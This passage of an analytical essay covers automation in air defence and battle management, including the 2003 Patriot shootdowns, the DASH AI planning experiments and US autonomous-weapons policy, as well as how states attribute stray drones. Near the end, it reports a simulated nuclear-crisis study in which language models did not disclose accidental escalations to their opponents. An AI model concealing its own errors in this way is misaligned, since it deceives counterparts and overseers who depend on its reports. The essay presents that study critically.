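The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to the board, the crew decided to fire, so requiring a human decision did not prevent the mistake. They had a minute to decide, but almost all the information they could consult supported the wrong answer.

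Soon afterwards, a US F-16 pilot who thought an enemy radar had locked on to his jet fired a missile at a Patriot battery's radar. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the first US policy on autonomous weapons, reconstructs the launch in *Army of None* (2018). The launchers were on standby, so they could not fire. An officer at battalion level ordered the crew to make them ready, meaning to keep the option of firing in case the threat was real. But the battery was in automatic mode, and once the launchers were ready, it fired before the officer could decide.

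### What the inquiries and John Hawley concluded

In a summary published in 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, destroying eight for certain and one probably. The task force also found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly and that the different air defence systems shared too little information. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

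Mistakes may nevertheless have been rare relative to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot fire units, and the task force pointed out that with so many flights even a very unlikely failure could kill somebody. If the system had wrongly labelled one sortie in 20,000 as a missile, there would have been two false labels alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a fifth of the missile labels would have been wrong. The Tornado's label, anti-radiation missile, was even less likely to be right, because Iraq's air force did not fly during the war and so had no aircraft in the air to launch one.

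After the war, an Army general asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, to find out why crews had trusted the system so completely. Hawley had worked on Patriot since its early years. He argues in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had automated the crew's work without thinking enough about what was left for them to do, a mistake Bainbridge had warned about in industrial plants. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army did not incorporate this into training, which was mostly routine drills. It also moved people between jobs too often for them to become experts.

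Hawley concludes that supervising automation takes more expertise than following its instructions, and that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice. The task force's recommendation is therefore harder to carry out than it sounds. Adding a consent button to a Patriot console is fairly easy, but a crew that has seen only correct classifications in training has little reason to doubt the next one. Crews need to practise with false tracks, failed IFF and misleading labels.

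In the countdown example, if practice cut the average checking time from 30 seconds to 10, the operator would finish 63% of the checks instead of 28%, but the battery would still fire on about two of the five jets. Training also cannot supply missing information. The Tornado's crew would have needed better information about the traffic as well as better habits.

### Faster plans in the DASH experiments

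Battle managers also make less urgent decisions, such as which aircraft or weapon should deal with which target. The US Air Force has tested software for this work in DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Companies build tools alongside military crews, and the organisers compare the results with those of crews working unaided.

The task in DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the AI tools gave recommendations in less than ten seconds. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy "on par with human performance".

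Major General Robert Claude, who worked with the team behind the experiment, was more cautious. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the software's plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. An error like this is easy to miss because the plan looks reasonable to anyone who has not checked the forecast. Claude blamed the errors on the short development time and said a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

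The reported gains in speed vary widely. By Claude's figures, the software was about 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, spoke of recommendations "16-fold faster" (Collins, 2026, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*). The two officers were probably measuring different things, so neither figure is a good guide to how much time a crew would save.

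DASH 3, held in September 2025, involved planning whole operations, such as an air strike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base, or protecting a drifting Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the official account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", and that the tools could produce a plan in under a minute. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

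These are the Air Force's own initial results, and they compare the best machine with typical people. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund added several caveats. The organisers deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool first reworked all the data into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and making such plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that a unit can carry out.

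The organisers also simulated the weather by hand, announcing closed airfields or delays. DASH 3 therefore cannot show whether the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake that Claude described after DASH 2.

In 2026, the Air Force continued the series with a larger experiment called MASH, which brought together tools from earlier rounds. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports that the service saw faster decisions. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, points out that air battle managers may prepare options that use space or cyber weapons but have no authority to carry them out. Faster software does not remove this limit. The crew still waits ten minutes if the officer with the authority takes that long to answer, even when software produces the plan in ten seconds.

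In another DASH round, which the Air Force reported in September, a Space Force member led a mixed crew. According to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, researchers measured the crew's workload and found that both services faced similar demands. There appear to be no published error rates from either 2026 round to compare with the 97% from DASH 3.

### How long checking takes

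The software in DASH 2 produced 6,000 plans in one hour, about 300 for each problem. A person who spent one minute on each plan would need 100 hours to check them. Nobody needs to read them all, but a person or a machine has to decide which ones to read.

Checking even ten plans uses up much of the time the software saves. In Claude's comparison, the software took eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. At one minute per check, the crew with software would finish in just over ten minutes, about a third less time. If each check took longer than 95 seconds, the crew would have been quicker writing its own three plans.

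Software can rank the plans so that a person starts with the best and stops at the first one that works. If 70% of the plans are valid, the person checks 1.4 on average, and if 90% are valid, 1.1. That improvement helps a busy crew more than another thousand plans would. The Department of War says one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

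These averages assume that the plans fail for unrelated reasons. If the ranking program doesn't account for the weather, its first 20 plans may all use infrared weapons on a cloudy day, and a person who rejects the first will get a second with the same flaw. A separate program could check simple facts, such as whether a sensor works in cloud or an aircraft has enough fuel, before a person sees the plan. The person could then concentrate on questions that are harder to write as rules, such as whether the target is worth the risk.

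A 97% success rate can still leave a large chance of error over many decisions. If a crew accepted one plan for each of 20 problems without checking, and each plan had a 3% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad plan would be about 46%. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the plans are for. A bad refuelling route may only waste time, while choosing the wrong weapon against an incoming missile could get people killed.

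The DASH results are of little help in understanding the mistakes that killed the airmen in 2003, because the crews in DASH 2 received targets that somebody had already identified, and the Patriot failures were mainly failures of identification. A tool that chose the ideal weapon against the Tornado in eight seconds would have made the accident happen sooner, because it would not have corrected the identification.

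### The case for delegating

The main argument for automatic action is that some attacks leave too little time for anything else. Suppose eight missiles arrive together and each leaves 47 seconds for a decision, as in the earlier example. A person who needs 20 seconds for each missile can decide on only two in time. Giving that person a veto instead would not help much, because they would have to follow eight countdowns at once.

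A second argument concerns competition. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 and Bloomberg reviewed. The doctrine envisages a move to systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. According to the text, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Supporters can also point out that jamming may cut a drone off from anyone who could approve its actions, and that people make mistakes too, as the 48% in DASH 3 suggests.

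The argument that machines must decide because people lack time is convincing for close defence against fast missiles, but it applies to fewer cases than its supporters sometimes imply. In the earlier example, a slow drone leaves 430 seconds, enough for one person to decide on each of 21 drones arriving together. Faster planning software may let an opponent launch more attacks, but it does not make a missile already in the air arrive sooner. A drone that has lost its link can return home without attacking, although its mission then fails.

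Competition gives each side a reason to let machines decide, even if both would be safer deciding more slowly. If two rivals set their defences to automatic, a false track on one side can lead to a real launch, which then triggers a response from the other side's software. The doctrine states that relying on AI alone raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and that clear ethical guidelines are needed, but it does not provide them.

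### Ways to keep people in charge

Commanders can set limits on automatic fire in advance, when they have time to consult pilots, engineers and lawyers, instead of judging each shot. They might let a battery fire by itself only at objects on a ballistic path, coming from one direction, during the next two hours. But a bad limit causes the same mistake every time. The criteria that made the Tornado look like a missile were also set in advance, and they were too broad. Staff could test new criteria on recordings of friendly flights and count the false alarms before letting a battery use them.

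Restricting automatic fire by place and target reduces the number of friendly aircraft at risk. Suppose a battery's software observes friendly aircraft two million times during a campaign and mistakes one observation in a million for a missile, or two on average. If only a tenth of the observations occur in airspace where the battery may fire automatically, the expected number of mistakes that could trigger automatic fire falls to 0.2. This restriction leaves friendly pilots less airspace, and there is little to spare below a few hundred feet. Restricting the type of target offers less protection than it seems to. The F/A-18, for example, crossed a part of the sky where the system had displayed a ballistic missile.

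Limits can also go out of date. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The drones may find individual tanks in the same area, but it is unclear whether the commander's decision still covers them. A time limit would help by requiring the drones to get new approval or break off if they arrive too late.

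Earlier detection gives people more time without disadvantaging friendly pilots, but against a fast missile each extra kilometre of range adds only about three seconds. Weapons that work at short range also let a crew wait longer before firing. If the crew can wait until the target is 2 km away instead of 5 km, it gains 10 seconds against the fast missile and a minute against the slow drone.

Crews can use that time only if their preparations do not commit them to firing. They should be able to ready a launcher, repeat an IFF query and call a neighbouring unit before deciding whether to fire. The order to ready the launchers in April 2003 was meant to be this kind of preparation.

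Together these measures would limit automatic fire mainly to the close defence of a ship or base against missiles. That defence would still need trained supervisors to notice when the limits no longer fit the situation. The crew of the Gettysburg had more time than a Patriot crew does and still trusted faulty identification data.

### US policy on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

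The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each shot. It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Just Security notes that the phrase has no formal definition. In 2016, US diplomats said the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

Other requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request more input. The controls must make clear to trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do by itself. This rule is directly relevant to what went wrong with the F/A-18. The armed forces must also test weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.

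Under the directive, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before they enter service. Some supervised defences are exempt from this review. They may protect bases or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, provided they select equipment, not people, as targets. Another exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt systems must still allow for human judgement and pass their tests.

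The argument for delegation is strongest in the cases the exemption covers, because they allow the least time to decide. Patriot killed three people in cases of this kind. An incoming missile is equipment with no one aboard, but the battery may have mistaken a crewed jet for a missile.

The directive also leaves out unarmed drones and systems that are not weapons, so it is unclear how far it applies to software that only recommends plans, like the DASH tools, even if a hurried crew accepts nearly everything the software proposes. Just Security raises the same question about AI that plans and carries out several steps of an operation, and wants the Pentagon to answer it. Human Rights Watch (2023) has broader objections. It wants transparent reviews and limits on waivers, notes that the directive does not bind the CIA, and calls for national laws and a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous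 weapons and regulate others.

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the 2023 directive and ordered a review every year after that. The update is meant to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". No updated version appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest available, though the department may have finished a revision without releasing it.

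Officials describe current practice as stricter than the directive. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon has not directly denied it. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, as saying troops must be "very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force.

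Written safeguards also need people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system in use. In February, only three of the ten authorised posts were filled in the division that helps teach these principles. The principles come from a memo and are not binding, so the review does not show that any project broke Directive 3000.09.

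The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with the first deadlines. These deadlines cover careers in robotics, talks with Congress about the command's powers, and the choice of a commander, but not the limits on automatic fire.

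## How states respond when a drone strays or is shot down

After a drone has crashed or been shot down, governments usually have hours or days to decide what its flight meant and whether to protest or retaliate. They may still lack evidence, because the drone may be in pieces and only its owner knows the planned route. Officials have to answer three questions that are easy to run together:

- Who owned the drone?
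- Did the owner intend it to fly where it did?
- If not, did somebody else decide where it went, or did nobody?

### One drone over Estonia, three accounts

On 19 May 2026, a drone flew from Russian airspace into south-eastern Estonia. Latvia had warned Estonia about it, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media (2026). Romanian F-16s based in Lithuania were on a training flight for NATO's Baltic air policing mission, and a Latvian control centre led the interception. The pilots identified the drone by eye and shot it down with a single missile. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) gives the time of the shootdown as 12:14. No NATO fighter had previously shot down a drone over the Baltic states, according to Lithuania's public broadcaster, LRT (2026).

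In AP's *NATO jet shoots down what's believed to be a Ukrainian drone* (2026), Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, says officials decided to shoot the drone down because of its trajectory. He thought Ukraine had most probably aimed it at a Russian target. Ukraine apologised about two hours later and confirmed that the drone was its own. Defense News quotes the Ukrainian foreign ministry as saying that Russia redirects Ukrainian drones into the Baltics with electronic warfare and "does this on purpose". Newsday (2026) points out that the apology did not specify what had happened to this drone.

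In April, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that the Baltic states and Finland would "face consequences" for allegedly opening their airspace to Ukrainian drones. Hours before the shootdown, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without evidence, that Latvia planned to let Ukraine launch drones from Latvian soil. Pevkur said Estonia had not given Ukraine permission to use its airspace and Ukraine had not asked for it (Gayle and Schultz, 2026, *What to make of Ukrainian drones in NATO airspace*).

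All three accounts agree on who owned the drone:

| Account | Did Ukraine intend the path? | Whose decision sent it there? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | No | Nobody's: jamming pushed it off course |
| Redirection | No | Russia's |
| Open airspace | Yes | Ukraine's, with Baltic consent |

Estonia's military blamed Russian jamming and false navigation signals but did not say that Russia had steered the drone, so its statement fits either of the first two accounts. The third account is hard to reconcile with the shootdown. Russia also made its accusation before the flight, so it cannot be based on evidence from the flight.

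Other Ukrainian drones had already hit a power station chimney in Estonia and fallen into a lake in Lithuania. A week before the shootdown, one struck an empty oil refinery in Latvia, and the country's prime minister and defence minister resigned over it. An accident can have serious political consequences even when a friendly country causes it and the site is empty.

### What evidence could decide between them

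The published details of the flight are hard to reconcile. According to the Estonian military, the drone entered in the south-east at noon and headed north-east, but it fell near Põltsamaa, more than 100 km to the north-west of that corner. To get there by 12:14, it would have needed to average about 120 m/s, more than twice the speed of a typical propeller-driven attack drone. Defense News puts the crash just before 13:00, which would fit a propeller-driven drone better. Either the drone turned sharply or the military's statement contains a mistake. A recorded radar track would show which, and a sharp turn would be an important clue.

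If a memory chip survived in the wreckage, investigators might recover the drone's programmed route. A route through Estonia would support the Russian account, and one that stayed over Russia would count strongly against it. The chip might also hold the positions that the drone calculated in flight. If these suddenly differed from the radar track by several kilometres, false signals had probably misled the drone.

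But false signals would not prove that Russia meant to send the drone to Estonia. Russia also has reason to jam and spoof around its own oil terminals and bases, and a drone deflected from one of these could end up in Estonia by accident. Spoofing is about as likely if the drone strayed by accident as if Russia redirected it, so finding it would be weak evidence for either explanation. A false signal that kept changing to hold the drone on course for Estonia would be much stronger evidence of intent, as would an intercepted order.

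A small heading error can carry a drone over a border without anyone intending it. Suppose a drone is flying at 50 m/s inside Russia, parallel to the Estonian border and 20 km from it, when jamming turns it 5 degrees towards the border. It will cross after about 230 km, or 77 minutes.

The number of strays is weaker evidence of steering than it seems. If jamming scattered drones equally in all directions, some would drift west into the Baltic states and others east into Russia, but the Baltic governments would count only those that came west. To test whether drones drift west more often than chance would predict, investigators would need Ukraine's records of every drone launched along the route, including those that never arrived. Ukraine has good reason to keep these records secret.

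### Poland, Turkey and Romania

On 10 September 2025, NATO fighters took off to shoot down Russian drones over Poland. Nineteen drones crossed the border, according to Euromaidan Press' *Europe's sleepwalk into danger* (2025). Clingendael (2025), a Dutch research institute, reports that the Kremlin denied responsibility, saying that it had planned no strikes on Polish territory and that nobody had provided evidence that the drones were Russian. Either claim could be true without the other, since one concerns Russia's targets and the other who owned the drones.

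The foreign ministers of Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine called the incursion a "deliberate and coordinated strike", while President Trump suggested it could have been a mistake, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025). NATO opened an investigation.

The number of drones that entered Poland makes an accident less likely, but how much less depends on whether they strayed independently or from a shared cause. Suppose Russia launched 400 drones and each had an independent 1% chance of straying into Poland. On average four would stray, and the chance of 19 or more would be less than one in ten million. But if one jammer affected a whole group flying the same route, 19 could stray as easily as one. Investigators would need to know whether the drones entered at different places and times.

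Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty without waiting to learn whether the drones had come on purpose or by mistake. A member can invoke Article 4 when it feels threatened, and doing so commits nobody to use force. NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defence along its eastern border. Both measures make sense in either case.

Turkey had even less information three months later. On 15 December 2025, its F-16s intercepted an unidentified drone approaching from the Black Sea, and Turkish forces shot it down. *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone* (Yaylali, 2025) reports that the drone was small and hard to detect, and the crews could not easily determine its height or speed. They combined radar with cameras, electronic warfare equipment and early warning aircraft or stations to confirm the track. The drone probably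 broke into very small pieces, which made the search for evidence harder.

The ministry did not say whose drone it was. It warned both Russia and Ukraine to be more careful, which was about the only response available to a government that could not publicly answer any of the three questions. The warning avoided a false accusation, but whoever sent the drone faced no particular consequences.

Governments are becoming less reluctant to shoot down drones that enter their airspace, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back*. They had held back for fear of escalation. On 24 July 2026 a Romanian F-16 destroyed a drone over Romania. According to The News International's *Romanian F-16 fighter jet shoots down drone over its airspace* (2026), radar had detected it over the Black Sea at about 9:40, and the pilot fired at about 11:00 over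 uninhabited land. The roughly 80 minutes between detection and firing left enough time to choose where the wreckage would fall. Letting the drone fly on would also have been risky. In May, one carrying explosives had crashed in the Romanian city of Galați and injured two people.

### When an accident is a convenient excuse

A state that wants to test its neighbour can exploit uncertainty about intent. It can send a drone across the border, see which radars switch on and how quickly fighters arrive, and then blame a navigation fault. Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem* describes some Russian missiles and drones that strayed or fell at NATO's border after Ukrainian defences hit them, and other flights that look like surveillance or deliberate tests.

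A government that accepts every claim of accident lets an opponent probe its defences and lose only the drones. Treating every stray as an attack punishes honest mistakes and gives owners a reason to deny that a drone is theirs instead of apologising. A missile crew faces a similar choice between false alarms and misses, but a government can usually delay its decision.

Ukraine's admission that it owned the drone over Estonia is good evidence of ownership, because the admission embarrassed Ukraine with a friendly country. Ukraine's claim that Russia steered the drone on purpose needs independent evidence, because it shifts the blame to Ukraine's enemy. Russia had nothing to lose by issuing its denial over Poland, so the denial proves little.

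An owner who says a drone strayed by accident could support the claim by handing over the launch time, the programmed route and any data received in flight, which the other side could compare with its own radar recordings. Refusing would not prove bad faith, because the same data could reveal how the drones get past air defences. But an owner who keeps reporting accidents without sharing data or changing anything becomes harder to believe.

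A government can respond to the danger from a drone without first establishing a motive, as Estonia did and as a ship's crew can in self-defence. If it shoots down any drone that threatens people on the ground, and asks for compensation when the owner is known, a false excuse becomes less useful and the government doesn't have to disprove it. But it must be much surer of intent before retaliating against another country, because striking back for an accident could start a fight that both sides wanted to avoid.

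### What happens when the lost aircraft has no crew

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses the two incidents to introduce a theory of "remote-controlled restraint", which holds that governments feel less anger over losing a drone than a crewed aircraft, and less need to destroy the weapon that hit it. Two incidents cannot establish this, and Russia may have reacted more strongly to the jet partly because it was the second loss in two months.

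He therefore ran an experiment with 28 people who had military experience. He assigned them at random to seven teams, each acting as a US military planning cell with 30 minutes to propose a response. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft flying over a US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same.

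None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. Players on the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite more attacks.

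The result is unlikely to be luck, even with only seven teams. If aircraft type made no difference and three teams would have called for strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three with crewed aircraft is 1 in 35. But the crewed version also included four deaths, so the game cannot separate the effect of having people on board from the effect of their deaths.

In a survey experiment with 158 US military officers, some read about an attack on a drone and others about an attack on a crewed aircraft whose pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. Each officer chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses for the drone, even compared with the case in which the pilot was rescued. Officers apparently consider an attack on a crewed aircraft worse than one on a drone, even when everyone survives.

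All the participants were serving or former members of the US military, and elected leaders may care more about public anger. Participants were also told who had fired and where the aircraft was, so they were judging a clear attack on their own drone. The experiment provides little evidence of how officials would respond to an uncertain incursion by a foreign drone, which is what the Estonian and Polish governments faced.

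### Iran in 2019 and the Black Sea in 2023

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a US Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The two countries disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the lack of a wider war mainly to the drone having no crew.

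The shootdown still nearly led to air strikes. Trump said he had called them off ten minutes beforehand because the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. He also said he found it hard to believe that the shootdown was intentional and suggested that an Iranian officer had made a mistake. Doubt about who decided to shoot down a drone can therefore help a leader who wants a reason not to retaliate.

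An Iranian commander later claimed that his forces had spared a crewed US patrol aircraft flying near the drone. If that is true, the drone's lack of a crew made Iran more willing to shoot, as well as making the United States less willing to respond.

In the second case, on 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea and harassed it by dumping fuel on it. The US military said one fighter then hit the drone's propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. Two days later, the United States released footage from the drone's camera. It shows a fighter releasing fuel as it passes. The picture cuts out at the moment of the alleged collision, and when it returns, the propeller is damaged.

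The video made the Russian account very hard to believe. A drone can record events that would otherwise be known only from a pilot's word. The video could not show what the Russian pilot intended, but US officials thought the harassment was deliberate and the collision probably unintentional. The United States protested, the two defence ministers spoke by telephone, and American drones kept flying over the Black Sea. Neither government took military action over the incident.

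In both cases the United States owned the lost drone, quickly knew who was responsible, and had many other drones. Lin-Greenberg expects a country with a small fleet to lose patience sooner, because each loss takes away more of its capability.

### Accidents at machine speed

According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), accidents have raised tensions between countries many times but have not led to escalation. Governments in those cases could usually take time to find out what had happened, but they may have less time as forces become more autonomous.

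RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which both people and AI systems influenced the course of a crisis. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve, so the other side might mistake a malfunction for another signal. The report suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. The report is exploratory, and a single game can show that such escalation is possible but not how often it would happen.

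*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, took the place of the players in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On 46 turns across 18 of the games, the simulation replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident. The affected models did not disclose the accidents, and their opponents interpreted the moves as deliberate aggression. GPT-5.2, for instance, identified its opponent's signals as unreliable but attributed this to the opponent's character without considering a malfunction.

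The paper describes this as a bias that people share. But the opponents may have had good reason to assume intent, because they saw only the moves and had no equivalent of wreckage or a radar recording to check. If a player escalates on purpose in 20% of turns and by accident in 5%, four out of five of its escalations are deliberate, so assuming intent is usually correct. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that every accident made a move more severe, so the design pushed the games towards escalation.

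The players were also language models rather than people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares the two in a simulated US–China crisis, cites earlier findings that language models differ significantly from humans in psychological tests. The accident results are therefore more relevant to governments that might consult such models in a crisis than to predicting how officials would act without them.

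In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. They varied how much autonomy a military system had and measured, among other things, how much people blamed drone operators for mistakes that killed civilians. Blame within the country that used the system is a separate issue from whether a foreign government would forgive the same accident, which is probably more important for escalation.

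### Safer incidents, but more of them

Drones may make crises safer because losing one kills no crew, so the owner can let the loss pass. But they may also add to the danger, because governments send drones where they would not send pilots and opponents shoot at them more readily. In an earlier abstract of his study, Lin-Greenberg claims that drones increase how often states use force but help to limit escalation. In the published version, he adds that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more likely to shoot down a rival's drones, as he found in another wargame. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes his description of drones as creating "new rungs on the escalation ladder".

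Both can be true because one concerns the risk from each incident and the other the number of incidents. Multiplying them gives the expected number of times that a loss leads to armed retaliation:

| Aircraft lost | Losses in ten years | Chance that each leads to retaliation | Expected retaliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| Drones, some extra incidents | 8 | 4% | 0.32 |
| Drones, many extra incidents | 15 | 4% | 0.6 |

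In this invented example, each drone loss is five times less likely to cause retaliation, so drones reduce the total risk as long as they cause fewer than five times as many losses. The wargames and the two American cases support the assumption that the risk per loss is lower. Nobody appears to have measured both the risk per loss and the number of losses for the same countries over the same period, so it is unclear whether drones reduce the total risk for real forces.

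The calculation also includes only the reaction of the drone's owner. A stray attack drone has no crew, but it can kill people on the ground in a country outside the war. That country's government then has to judge intent from incomplete evidence, and the restraint that Lin-Greenberg measured may not apply. If the Latvian refinery had been full of workers, an apology would probably not have been enough, and Latvia would have had to decide how to divide the blame between Ukraine and Russian jamming.

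*Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the agreement that the US and Soviet navies used for encounters at sea. It would give states a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. For this to help when a drone strays, states would also need to agree which flight records the owner should supply, how soon, and how to remove details that an enemy could exploit. States could then clear up an accident within days, though a state that had sent the drone on purpose could still supply false records or none.
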